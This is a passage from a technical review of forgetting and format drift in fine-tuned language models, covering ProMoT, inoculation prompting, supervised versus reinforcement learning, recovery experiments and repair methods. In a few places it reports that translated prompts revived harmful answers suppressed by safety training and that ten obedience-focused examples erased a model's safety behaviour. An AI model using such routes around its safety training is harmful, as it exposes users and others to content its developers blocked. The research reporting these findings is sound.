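| TriviaQA | 17.58 | 0.15 | 17.64 | 0.03 | 13.63 |
| WebQuestions | 9.70 | 0.05 | 11.07 | 0.05 | 9.40 |
| English to German | 3.97 | 0.00 | 2.02 | 0.67 | 15.52 |
| XSum (news summaries) | 6.41 | 0.00 | 7.02 | 0.03 | 1.49 |
| WikiLingua (summaries of instructions) | 4.59 | 0.00 | 4.84 | 0.05 | 1.14 |
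| CB (similar to RTE) | 46.43 | 73.21 | 66.07 | 16.07 | 41.07 |
| WiC (same meaning of a word or not) | 49.69 | 50.00 | 51.41 | 50.63 | 50.16 |

After full fine-tuning on RTE, the model could do only the two tests that also have answers like "True" and "False". Its average over all eight tests, which include English to Romanian translation, fell only from 17.5 to 15.4, because a large gain on CB offset much of the loss on other tests.

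After training on English-to-French translation, the fully fine-tuned model wrote French when asked for German. The ProMoT model wrote German, and its German was better than before training. It seems to have learned something about translation in general while the soft prompt stored the instruction to write French. Summarisation still got worse with ProMoT, with the XSum score falling from 6.41 to 1.49.

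Wang and colleagues also trained on both tasks at once. Ordinary fine-tuning on the mixture preserved most of the TriviaQA score, at 15.76, but the English-to-German score fell to 0.88. ProMoT with a separate soft prompt for each task scored 16.99 on TriviaQA, 18.83 on English to German and 4.50 on XSum. More varied training data therefore reduced format specialisation, but two tasks were too few to prevent it.

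### Why the prompt has to come first

Three variants of the RTE experiment show which parts of ProMoT are necessary.

| Method | RTE | TriviaQA | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft prompt and model trained together | 90.97 | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| Model trained with a random, fixed soft prompt | 92.06 | 0.83 | 0.00 |
| Model trained with a written example before each input | 90.97 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| ProMoT with a written example before each input | 93.86 | 17.82 | 6.94 |

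Training the soft prompt and model together uses the same parameters as ProMoT but gives almost none of the benefit. A random soft prompt does not help either, because it does not make the model produce the format when fine-tuning starts.

The researchers did not try the two stages in reverse order, but doing so would give the same model as ordinary fine-tuning. The model would be fine-tuned first, and removing the soft prompt trained afterwards would leave it unchanged.

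The kind of parameters trained in the first stage also matters. After training on English to French, the model scored 15.5 on English to German with a soft prompt, but only 1.2 to 1.9 with LoRA. Wang and colleagues suggest that a soft prompt may work better because it resembles the written descriptions of formats that the model has seen in ordinary text.

### How far the results carry over

Some of ProMoT's gains look more impressive than they are because the starting scores were low. Before training, mT5 could hardly translate English to German, scoring 3.97, while PaLM 8B scored 23.85. After training on English to French, PaLM's English to German score was 3.77 with full fine-tuning and 19.33 with ProMoT. ProMoT again preserved far more than full fine-tuning, but PaLM did not improve on any of the eight tests. The gain in German may therefore depend on the model translating badly to begin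 with.

All the models had fewer than 15 billion parameters, and none were instruction-tuned. Wang and colleagues left out FLAN-T5, an instruction-tuned model, because its training had already covered their test tasks. Models with less training may depend more on format. *Amuro and Char* (2024) fine-tuned versions of the OLMo model saved at different points in its pretraining. The early versions' performance depended heavily on whether the test prompts had the same format as the training data, while later versions were better at following instructions in other formats.

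ProMoT also needs labelled examples in both stages, so it does not help a team that has none. If the utility had labels, it could stop after the first stage. The soft prompt alone came within 1.5 points of ProMoT on RTE and 2.0 on English-to-French translation, and it leaves the model's weights unchanged. The second stage is worthwhile if sorting needs the extra accuracy, or if the utility expects the training to improve related tasks.

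### Format drift in instruction-tuned models

Current chat models have learned to follow many kinds of instruction, which might protect them from format specialisation. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested this with three instruction-tuned models in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, though they did not test ProMoT. They trained each model for one pass over 50,000 mathematics problems with worked solutions, at a learning rate of 0.00001. They then told it to answer multiple-choice questions with only A, B, C or D.

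| Model | Broke the instruction, before → after | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 11.4% → 63.7% | 69.4% → 68.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 59.9% → 88.1% | 55.4% → 52.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 20.5% → 99.9% | 54.5% → 47.9% |

The models had started writing solutions in the style of the mathematics data. After training, 53% of Qwen3-4B's answers contained the box that the training data put around final results, up from none. Its accuracy barely changed because the researchers extracted the chosen letter from whatever the model wrote. The model had kept its knowledge, but software that expects a single letter would have failed on most of its answers.

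Ren, Deng and colleagues distinguish two ways in which training can damage existing behaviour:

- **Collision** comes from a few training tokens that the model considered very unlikely. They measure this by the squared length of $e_y-\pi$, which they call the token's energy and which cannot exceed 2. In the three-output example, the first push has an energy of 1.94.
- **Erosion** comes from many small updates in the same direction. Solutions often begin with phrases such as "To solve this", and each one makes such openings slightly more likely in other tasks too.

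Ignoring high-energy tokens during training should prevent collisions but not erosion. Leaving out tokens with an energy above 1.8 did not help Qwen3-4B, which broke the instruction in 65.4% of answers. Lowering the limit to 1.0 reduced this to 51.5%, but the model's score on school mathematics fell from 89.2% to 79.5%, below its score before training.

Changing the headings around the training text worked better. The test questions used the headings "Question" and "Answer". When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B on the same mathematics under the headings "Problem" and "Result", the model broke the instruction in only 31.5% of answers and learned the mathematics just as well. When the test questions also used "Problem" and "Result", however, it broke the instruction in 94.9% of answers. The drift was largely tied to the training headings, much as ProMoT ties a format to its soft prompt.

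Changing the headings hardly helped Qwen2.5-1.5B, which still broke the instruction in 99.5% of answers. As a precaution, the utility could easily use different headings in the training data and in customer conversations, but it would still have to check the replies.

### A written instruction as the removable part

Wang and colleagues found that a written example did not prevent format specialisation, but a written instruction can prevent it in a stronger model. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics questions whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. After ordinary training, the model used both Spanish and capitals even for unrelated questions. When every training prompt began with "You always speak in Spanish" and the test prompts did not, the model answered in English but still often used capitals.

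Their explanation resembles the reasoning behind ProMoT. If the instruction already makes the model write Spanish, the model gives Spanish answers a high probability, and training does little to change the weights so that it writes Spanish everywhere. The instruction has to describe the habit for this to work. In a related experiment on insecure code, irrelevant text of a similar kind had no such effect.

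This may also explain why the written example failed with mT5. GPT-4.1 follows instructions well enough that a sentence can produce the habit before training starts. A pretrained mT5 probably responded less strongly to one example, so it still had to learn the format during training.

A written instruction needs no labelled data of its own and no separate training stage. The utility could put "Reply with only the name of a fault category" in every training prompt and leave it out when the model writes to customers. But the method can have side effects. The instruction about Spanish also made GPT-4.1 learn capitals less well, though this did not happen with Qwen2.5-7B.

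The habit can also return. Tan and colleagues brought such habits back with other prompts, and *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the prompts most likely to do this produced internal states similar to those in training. The model might therefore still reply with a category name when a customer's message resembles a fault report.

### Supervised training followed by reinforcement learning

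Many developers now use a different two-stage sequence, supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. The first stage again teaches format, but the format stays in the model's weights. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, studied this sequence with Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on two tasks:

- In a card game, the model must combine four cards into a sum that equals 24. During training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, as the prompt explained.
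- In a navigation task, the model must follow directions through city streets. It trained with compass directions such as "north" and took the test with relative ones such as "left".

They first fine-tuned the model on correct answers. They then either continued supervised training or switched to reinforcement learning, in which a program checked each answer and rewarded correct ones. Both options used the same amount of computing. The table gives the percentage of correct answers under the changed conditions, except for navigation with new directions, where it gives the percentage of correct steps.

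| Change in the test | After the first stage | More supervised training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| New card values, cards described in text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| New card values, cards shown in pictures | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| New directions, streets described in text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| New directions, streets shown in pictures | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Red cards after training on black ones | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
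| Other cities after training on New York | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

Further supervised training made the model worse in all six tests, and reinforcement learning made it better. The gains with new card values were small, and the model still failed most of those games. Part of the gain depended on letting the model revise its answers after feedback from the checker. In the text version of the card game, reinforcement learning added 0.5 points with one attempt and 6.0 with ten.

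The supervised stage was still necessary. When Chu and colleagues left it out, every reinforcement-learning run on the card game failed. The model's responses were long and rambling, so the checker could not extract an answer from them or reward the good ones. Some other models follow instructions well enough to be trained without this stage.

When supervised training went on too long, reinforcement learning could not restore performance with the new card values, and the model kept applying the old ones. Teams using this sequence should therefore stop supervised training soon after the model produces answers that the checker can read.

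### Was supervised training the problem, or its data?

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, argue that much of the failure came from using the same instructions in every training example. They tested a model on the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. The model trained with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right", and some test prompts replaced these with the numbers 1 to 4.

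After ordinary supervised training, Qwen2.5-7B solved 98% of puzzles with the usual word commands but none with numbered commands. When Lin and colleagues gave it the instructions for numbered commands but scored the old words as correct, it solved 93%. The model could still solve the puzzles, but its answers no longer depended on the part of the prompt that had stayed the same throughout training.

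They tried two changes to the training data. One replaced the commands with random words in each example and explained those words in the prompt. The other added written reasoning before each answer. The table gives Qwen2.5-7B's success rates in percent.

| Training | Sokoban, usual commands | Sokoban, numbered commands | Cards, usual values | Cards, values 11 to 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 98 | 0 | 61 | 6 |
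| Varied instructions | 91 | 89 | 78 | 7 |
| Written reasoning | 100 | 80 | 95 | 86 |
| Varied instructions and reasoning | 100 | 98 | 96 | 89 |
| Reinforcement learning | 90 | 69 | 93 | 80 |

Varied instructions solved the problem with Sokoban commands but barely helped with the new card values that Chu and colleagues had used. Those values also require sums with numbers the model had not practised, and the improvement there came from written reasoning. Fixed instructions therefore explain only part of the original result.

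The comparison does not show that a team can do without reinforcement learning, because Lin and colleagues took the written reasoning from another model, Qwen3-8B, which they had trained on the same tasks with reinforcement learning. They also chose the best version of each model by its average score over the tests, including the changed ones, which a real team could not do. Their reinforcement-learning runs needed 10 steps of supervised training first, because the untrained models earned almost no rewards.

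Training time and data quality also affect generalisation. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long, checked solutions. After one pass through the data, its results outside mathematics were mixed, and some were worse than before. After eight passes, its score had risen from 37.5% to 55.1% on programming and from 44.1% to 63.3% on graduate-level science. With lower-quality solutions, both scores fell below their starting points. Training on the better solutions also made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests.

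Another reply changes the training objective. In ordinary supervised training, the gradient for a token with probability $p$ is

$$\nabla\log p=\frac{\nabla p}{p}$$

so a token the model considered unlikely gets a very large weight. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, multiply each token's loss by $p$, treated as a constant, which cancels the division. They report better results than ordinary fine-tuning on mathematics and programming. Since the change mainly weakens the effect of surprising tokens, it may do little against the slow erosion that Ren, Deng and colleagues observed.

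The utility's training data would have the same weakness as the Sokoban data if every prompt listed the same twelve categories. The model could learn to ignore the list, and adding a thirteenth category would have no effect. To prevent this, the utility could vary the names and order of the categories between training examples and explain each name in the prompt. It could then rename the categories as codes and test the model on the reports it has sorted by hand. If the model still writes "burst main" when that category is listed as "C4", it has learned to ignore the list.

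## Recovery experiments: is the old ability erased or only hard to reach?

A model with format specialisation can fail at a task it is still able to do. Researchers test whether an ability has survived fine-tuning by trying to restore it with a small change that contains no information about the ability. If the change works, the model must have kept the ability. For example, if the utility's fine-tuned model stops answering questions about pumps but answers them correctly once an engineer rewords them, its weights still hold the facts.

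Some changes add information, however, and relearning can then look like recovery. If the utility retrains the model on 500 pump questions and its score rises, the model may have regained old knowledge or learned it again. The best control is a model that never had the ability and receives the same retraining. If the fine-tuned model improves much faster than the control, some of the ability survived.

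| Attempted recovery | What it could add | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the prompt | Hints about the answer | The same rewording with the original model |
| Remove part of the weight change | Part of the original weights | Removing a random part of the same size |
| Retrain on old examples | The ability itself | A model that never had it, or test questions left out of the retraining |
| Read the answer from the model's internal activity with a small trained classifier (a probe) | Whatever the probe learns | The same probe on a model that never had the ability |

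A failed attempt to recover an ability is weaker evidence than a successful one, because another method might have worked. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) examined methods that deliberately make a model forget chosen data. In its main experiments, retraining on as little as 10% of the removed data restored performance. But the loss looked permanent when researchers used a more selective method and retrained the model on unrelated data.

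### A skewed guess about the task

Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*, proposed that a language model implicitly infers which task a prompt contains, and that fine-tuning skews this inference towards the training tasks. They tested the idea on transformers that solve regression problems from examples in the prompt. Each problem's hidden weights $w$ came from either a short fixed list or a normal distribution. Fine-tuning on problems from the list made the model better at those problems and worse at the others.

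For such a mixture, the best prediction is a weighted average of two answers, one for each source of problems:

$$\hat y=g\,\hat y_{\text{list}}+(1-g)\,\hat y_{\text{cont}},\qquad \frac{g}{1-g}=\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{P(\text{prompt}\mid\text{list})}{P(\text{prompt}\mid\text{cont})}$$

$\alpha$ is the share of list problems in training. If $\alpha$ is 0.2 and the examples in a prompt are ten times as likely under the continuous distribution, $g$ is about 2% and the model gives the right kind of answer. If fine-tuning has the same effect as raising $\alpha$ to 0.98, $g$ becomes 83% for the same prompt. The prediction is then mostly wrong, although the model can still compute both answers.

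The researchers then used a method they called conjugate prompting to make the prompts look less like the fine-tuning data. They multiplied the outputs in a prompt by a constant and divided the model's prediction by the same constant. The problem still required the same ability, but its weights no longer resembled those on the list. In the example above, if scaling makes the prompt 1,000 times as likely under the continuous distribution, $g$ falls to about 5%. In the experiment, scaling recovered part of the lost accuracy.

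Most fine-tuning data for large language models is in English, so the researchers also translated prompts into other languages. This recovered some in-context learning that instruction tuning had weakened and some reasoning that training on code had weakened. It also brought back harmful answers that safety training had suppressed in ChatGPT. Translating a prompt does not teach the model new abilities, so the recovered abilities must have survived fine-tuning. Because the recovery was incomplete, the experiments do not show whether the rest was erased or is only hard to reach.

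*Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for models trained on several instruction datasets one after another. It attributes forgetting mainly to the model activating the wrong function rather than to training overwriting the old one.

### A thin wrapper over an intact skill

In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) looked for the old ability inside the network. They trained small transformers to count letters in strings. In one version, 99.9% of the counting questions in pretraining were about the letter *a* and 0.1% were about *b*. They then fine-tuned the model to count *b* in strings with exactly one more *b* than *a*, so it could answer by counting *a* and adding 1.

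Fine-tuning sharply reduced accuracy at counting *a*. When the researchers removed 5 to 15 neurons, that accuracy returned and accuracy on *b* fell. They call a small computation added to the old one a wrapper. If the old computation is $f(x)$, the fine-tuned model computes $g(f(x))$, where $g$ is the wrapper and here adds 1. The researchers used the old task to choose which neurons to remove, but deleting a few neurons is unlikely to teach a model to count, so the old ability probably survived fine-tuning.

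The result depended on the learning rate. After training at a hundredth of the average pretraining rate, a probe could still read the old count from the model's internal activity. At a tenth of the pretraining rate, the probe became less accurate in the version where *b* had been rare.

Jain and colleagues also used a control model that had never had the ability. They trained language models to write children's stories, fine-tuned them to suppress plot twists, and then trained them to write twists again. The table compares two suppressed models with a control that had never seen stories with twists. All three started at the same level.

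| Stories with a twist after retraining for | 0 steps | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twists suppressed at the higher learning rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Twists suppressed at the lower learning rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Never trained on twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The suppressed models improved faster, but the control had caught up by 3,000 steps, so a recovery test has to compare models early in retraining. Nearly all the published percentages are multiples of 1/16, which suggests very small samples of stories. The training loss is firmer evidence. In the suppressed models, it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level the controls never reached.

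### Facts that disappear and come back

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) controlled for relearning the other way, by testing the model on questions left out of the retraining. They pretrained a model on the biographies of 100,000 invented people, trained it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

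The researchers then retrained the model on questions about half of the original people and tested it on the other half. Accuracy was nearly 100% when they retrained it after the first 150 steps of the new training, and 96% when they retrained it at the end. The retraining data did not include the tested people's birthdays, so the model must have retained them. Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting, meaning that the model has kept its knowledge but no longer applies it to the task.

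The safety experiment is less conclusive. Ten training examples that told Llama-2-7B-Chat to be absolutely obedient reduced its safety score from 100% to 0%, and ten refusals raised it to about 99%. The original safety training probably survived, but the experiment had no control model that lacked that training. A model that had learned to refuse everything would also have scored well.

*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) explains why many facts can disappear at once. Suppose a model scores three possible answers to an old question as Boston 5, Denver 2 and Osaka 1. If the correct answers in the new training data are all cities like Osaka, training may add 6 to Osaka's score for every question, so the model now answers "Osaka". Subtracting 6 from Osaka's score restores the old answers, even though this correction contains no information about which answer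 belongs to which question.

In a small transformer trained on invented biographies, subtracting the shared shift from the scores removed the sudden collapse entirely but left a slower decline, caused by changes specific to each fact. Some of the lost recall also returned on its own during training. Once the model had learned the new facts individually, the shared shift hindered it, and further training partly reversed the shift.

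Palit and colleagues repeated the test on the language model OLMo 2 1B, using real facts it could recall before fine-tuning. They removed the single strongest direction from the change that fine-tuning made to each weight matrix. This restored most of the lost recall, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. Finding the direction requires the original weights, but the edit did not simply undo the training, because the edited model recalled more old facts than the unedited model at the same accuracy on new facts.

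Continuing to train on the new facts was a less reliable remedy. It brought back old facts when the new facts were arbitrary, such as the employers of invented people, but not when they were about real products and their manufacturers. A product's type gives a clue to its manufacturer, so the shared shift kept helping the model and training never reversed it.

### When a hidden ability starts to decay

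If fine-tuning continues long enough, it can erase a hidden ability. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained transformers on an artificial grammar and then on text that avoided half of its rules. The models soon stopped using the missing rules in the text they generated. But when a prompt used those rules, the models still interpreted them correctly and predicted what came next. This ability declined only after orders of magnitude more training steps.

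The two changes also depend differently on the learning rate $\eta$. A consistent push moves a weight by about $\eta t$ in $t$ steps, so it covers a distance $r$ in about $r/\eta$ steps. Random pushes partly cancel and move the weight by only about $\eta\sqrt t$, so the same distance takes about $(r/\eta)^2$ steps. Luo, Lee and colleagues found that the time until the models stopped using the rules grew as $1/\eta$, while the time until their internal representations decayed grew as $1/\eta^2$. Halving the learning rate therefore doubles the time needed to learn the new behaviour but quadruples the time before the old ability decays.

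They saw a similar delay in a transformer pretrained on two languages and then trained on only one. This is another reason for the utility to use a low learning rate and stop training once sorting accuracy levels off.

### Damage in words the new data never use

All the methods described so far recovered some of the old ability, but Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, describe damage that is much harder to undo. They continued pretraining several language models on Korean text and measured how much worse the models became at predicting English text and code. To locate the damage, they repeated the training with different groups of weights frozen.

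A language model scores each token by multiplying its internal state by a vector stored for that token, called the output embedding. In five models, freezing the output-embedding weights that received the weakest training signals prevented 31 to 51% of the forgetting without reducing what the models learned about Korean. Most of these weights belonged to tokens that were rare in the new text. Freezing a similar number of weights in the body of the network prevented only 0.4 to 12%.

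As in the earlier example with three possible outputs, each training step raises the score of the correct token and lowers the others. An English word that never occurs in the Korean text is never correct, so every step pushes its score down slightly. These pushes are tiny, but the usual training algorithm, Adam, rescales them:

$$\text{step size}=\eta\,\frac{|\hat m|}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon}$$

$\hat m$ is a running average of the gradient, and $\sqrt{\hat v}$ measures its typical size. If the gradient always points the same way, the two are almost equal in size, so even a tiny gradient can produce a step nearly as large as the learning rate. With the usual constant $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$, a gradient of $3\times10^{-8}$ gives a step that is 75% of the learning rate.

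Han and colleagues raised $\epsilon$ to $10^{-4}$ for the output embeddings only, which reduces that step to 0.03% of the learning rate. A weight with a gradient of $10^{-4}$ still gets half of a full step. Across seven models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, this setting prevented 39.4 to 67.9% of the forgetting, and on average the models learned Korean at least as well. Results varied between runs, and two of six runs with Pythia-410M gained little. The smallest model tested, with 160 million parameters, collapsed at its usual learning rate, and the setting did not help at that rate.

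Undoing the drift after training hardly helped. The researchers removed varying amounts of the movement that the unused embeddings had in common, which reversed at most 0.7%, 2.5% and 4.6% of the forgetting in the three models. Removing the rest of the change in these embeddings instead made forgetting 1.6 to 2.4 times as large. The rest of the change had apparently come to compensate for the shared drift, so changing either one upset the balance between them.

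This result does not prove that the models had lost their English. The researchers tried only a few kinds of edit, all in the same part of the model, and did not test how quickly the models could relearn English compared with ones that never knew it. Palit and colleagues restored facts in OLMo 2 1B after training on English facts by removing a shared direction from the body of the network. Han and colleagues edited the output embeddings of the same kind of model after training on Korean, and recovered only 0.7%.

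Differences in vocabulary may also explain why studies disagree about which layers to protect. When Zheng and colleagues froze the lowest layers, accuracy on the old biographies rose from 11% to 44%, but in one of the Korean experiments this made both retention and learning worse. The new biographies used much the same vocabulary as the old ones, while Korean text leaves most English tokens unused. Han and colleagues trained models on English instructions and, in those with separate input and output embeddings, found little of the damage in the output embeddings.

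The utility's training outputs would contain only the names of twelve categories, so nearly all other tokens would be missing. Han and colleagues did not test such a case, but the same mechanism could apply. LoRA normally leaves the output embeddings frozen. When the researchers also trained these embeddings at LoRA's usual high learning rate, forgetting increased 23-fold, so the utility should keep them frozen.

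### Repairing a model after training

Two recent methods try to restore general abilities while keeping the new skill. In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) assume that fine-tuning makes a few strong, useful changes and many weak, random ones. They subtract the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and use singular value decomposition to split each matrix of changes into components. For a square matrix, they delete every component whose singular value is below about 2.86 times the median and add the rest to the original weights.

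Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HyperRepair*, leave the fine-tuned weights alone and attach a small side network, which adds a correction to the model's final internal state $h$:

$$h_{\text{repaired}}=h+\lambda(x)\,s(x)$$

The correction is $s(x)$, and the gate $\lambda(x)$ should be near 1 for general prompts and near 0 for prompts from the specialised task. Another network generates the side network from the differences between the original and fine-tuned models' internal activity on 150 unlabelled prompts. The researchers must first train this generator on repairs of other models fine-tuned from the same original.

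| | Abro and Tahir | Tang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models needed | Original and fine-tuned | Original, fine-tuned and nine other fine-tuned versions |
| Data needed | None | Labelled examples for 15 general tests, and unlabelled prompts from the nine other tasks |
| Time to repair one more model | Minutes | Under a minute, once the generator is trained |
| Lost performance restored | 81% | About 78% for Qwen2.5-7B and 50% for Llama-3.1-8B |
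| Score kept on the new task | 97.3% | 99.5% |

The restoration figures are not directly comparable. Abro and Tahir averaged over the 30 test results that had fallen by at least 3 points, while the other figures come from average scores over all 15 tests. Tang and colleagues emphasise that their repaired models reached 93.4% of the original general score, but the fine-tuned models were already at about 82% before the repair.

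The worst loss in Abro and Tahir's experiments came from training Qwen3.5-4B on medical questions, which reduced its accuracy in school mathematics from 93.0% to 1.1%. The repair recovered 88% of the lost accuracy, bringing it back to about 82%. In another test, Qwen refused 96% of harmful requests before fine-tuning on a reasoning task and 81% afterwards. The repair raised the refusal rate to 94.5% without any safety data.

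Neither method proves that the fine-tuned model had kept its abilities, because deleting all the changes would restore the original model even if fine-tuning had erased them all. Abro and Tahir's repair does show that much of the damage can be separated from the new skill, and it gives better overall results than averaging the fine-tuned weights with the original ones.

Relearning is a serious possibility in *HyperRepair*, because the labelled examples came from the same kinds of tests as the evaluation and some repaired models scored higher than the original. On a set of difficult science questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 51.4% before fine-tuning and up to 70.4% after repair. The researchers could have measured relearning by training the same side network on the original model.

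The utility could use the first method now if it has both sets of weights. The second would suit a company that maintains many specialised versions of one model.

### Which losses look permanent?

| Ability | Most likely explanation | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Output format and instruction following | Failure of access | Some drift persists under new prompts |
| Refusing harmful requests | Probably failure of access | Ten new refusals could teach a general habit of refusing |
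| Recalling facts | Failure of access at first, then gradual loss of individual facts | How soon the gradual loss matters in large models |
| Simple learned skills, such as counting or using grammar rules | Failure of access after short training, real loss after very long training | Most evidence comes from small transformers |
| Mathematics and programming | Unclear | The largest repairs used the original weights or labelled examples |
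| Predicting text in a language the new data leave out | Partly real loss | Few researchers have compared relearning with a proper control |

A model can lose an old ability but keep a trace of it that makes relearning easier. *Lost but not erased* (2026) trained speech models on German and then on another language, imitating children adopted into a new language. The models could no longer use German well without retraining, but they relearned it faster than controls that had never been trained on it. They lost this advantage when the researchers replaced their earliest layers.

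A model that recovers an ability on average also may not recover every fact. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) cites work in which internal activity predicted how well different models would recover, but did not reliably identify which individual facts would return. If the utility's model has to state which valve supplies a street, the utility should test those facts after any repair.

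## Experiments that weigh new skill against retention

Repairing a fine-tuned model takes extra work and may not restore everything it lost, so researchers have also looked for training methods that cause less forgetting. Comparing these methods requires measuring both what a model learned and what it lost, because a model that barely changes will forget little without learning much.

Losing old abilities can also worsen results on the new task. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), supervised fine-tuning lowered general-ability scores by an average of 33.2 points. Some test questions required both old and new abilities, such as a mathematics problem whose answer had to be in lowercase letters.

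### Comparing methods at equal gain

Suppose the utility trains four versions of a model with different settings. It measures how much each version gains in sorting accuracy and how much it loses on questions about pumps.

| Version | Gain in sorting (points) | Loss on pump questions (points) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 1 |
| B | 24 | 2 |
| C | 24 | 9 |
| D | 18 | 3 |

The utility can discard C, because B gains as much and loses less, and D, because A gains more and loses less. The choice between A and B depends on how much the utility values each ability. Versions like A and B, which no other version beats on one measure without doing worse on the other, form the Pareto frontier. Researchers draw this frontier for each training method and check which method loses less at the same gain.

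The comparison is fair only if researchers try good settings for every method. It can also mislead if they keep just one version of each method. If C had scored 24.1 on sorting, a researcher who kept only the version with the highest gain would have reported a loss of 9 points for a method that could have lost only 2.

### Measuring how far a model has moved

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the original model's probability for an output $y$, and $\pi(y)$ is the fine-tuned model's, then

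$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_y \pi_0(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi_0(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

Suppose the original model gives "burst main" and "low pressure" a probability of 50% each for some report. If the fine-tuned model gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is

$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.9}+0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.1}\approx0.51$$

At 99% and 1% it is 1.61, and it would be zero if the probabilities had not changed. Swapping the two models gives 0.37 and 0.64 instead. The first version grows without limit as the new model's probability for an answer that was likely under the old model approaches zero, while the swapped version can't exceed 0.69 in this example.

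### Reinforcement learning and RL's Razor

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use (choosing the right software command for a user's request). They also trained a robot-control model with 7 billion parameters to pick up a can in a simulation. To measure retention, they tested the language model on six standard benchmarks and the robot model on opening and closing drawers.

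Supervised training used complete worked answers. In reinforcement learning, the model wrote 64 answers to each question, a program marked each one right or wrong, and training raised the probability of answers that scored above the group's average. The researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the frontiers.

For the same gain on the new task, reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised training. It left old abilities almost unchanged, whereas supervised training weakened them. The difference was largest in mathematics, where even small gains from supervised training came with a sharp loss in other abilities. Supervised training on chemistry led to much the same trade-off whether the model had 3, 7 or 14 billion parameters.

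To find out what determines forgetting, the researchers needed an experiment small enough to repeat hundreds of times. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and items of clothing, then trained it further on digits alone. In this further training, any even digit counted as a correct answer for an image of an even digit, so a 4 could be labelled 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8, and the network could reach full accuracy in many different ways. They then measured how much accuracy on clothing fell and used $R^2$ to check how well various quantities predicted the loss. An $R^2$ of 1 would mean that a quantity explained all the variation in forgetting.

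| Quantity | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| KL from the original to the fine-tuned model, on the new task | 0.96 |
| KL with the two models swapped | 0.93 |
| Total variation, another distance between probabilities | 0.80 |
| Change in internal activity | 0.52 to 0.55 |
| Size of the weight changes | 0.34 to 0.58 |

A team could calculate the best predictor from new-task inputs alone, without knowing which old abilities to test. Scaling each weight's change by that weight's importance to the old task, as elastic weight consolidation does, gave an $R^2$ of only 0.58. In the language models, KL divergence had an $R^2$ of 0.71, which is a strong relationship across many runs but leaves considerable uncertainty about any single model.

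### Why the model's own answers help

Reinforcement learning is on-policy, because the model trains on outputs that it produces itself. Ordinary supervised training is off-policy, because the outputs come from people or from another model. Let $S$ be the set of correct answers to a question and $p(S)$ the total probability that the current model gives them. For any set of probabilities $q$ that allows only correct answers,

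$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid S)\big)-\ln p(S)$$

The last term does not depend on $q$, so the divergence is smallest when $q$ equals $p(\cdot\mid S)$, in which the model's correct answers keep their original proportions. Sampling answers from the model and discarding the incorrect ones gives exactly this distribution.

In the digit task, suppose the network gives each of the five even digits 16% for an image of a 4, which leaves 20% for odd digits. Keeping only the correct answers raises each even digit to 20%, a divergence of $-\ln0.8\approx0.22$. If every even image is instead labelled 0 in the training data, the divergence is $-\ln0.16\approx1.83$. Both sets of labels are correct, but the second moves the network much further.

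Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal tested this by constructing "oracle" labels with the smallest possible divergence. Supervised training on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. They also found that supervised training on outputs from a model already trained with reinforcement learning gave the same trade-off between new skill and retention as reinforcement learning. Forgetting therefore depends on which answers the model learns, and supervised training can keep it low if the answers are suitable.

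Reinforcement learning also differs from supervised training by lowering the probability of wrong answers. To test whether this or on-policy training explains the reduced forgetting, the researchers compared on-policy and off-policy methods, with and without wrong answers, on the chemistry task. Both on-policy methods caused less forgetting than the off-policy ones, and using wrong answers made little difference.

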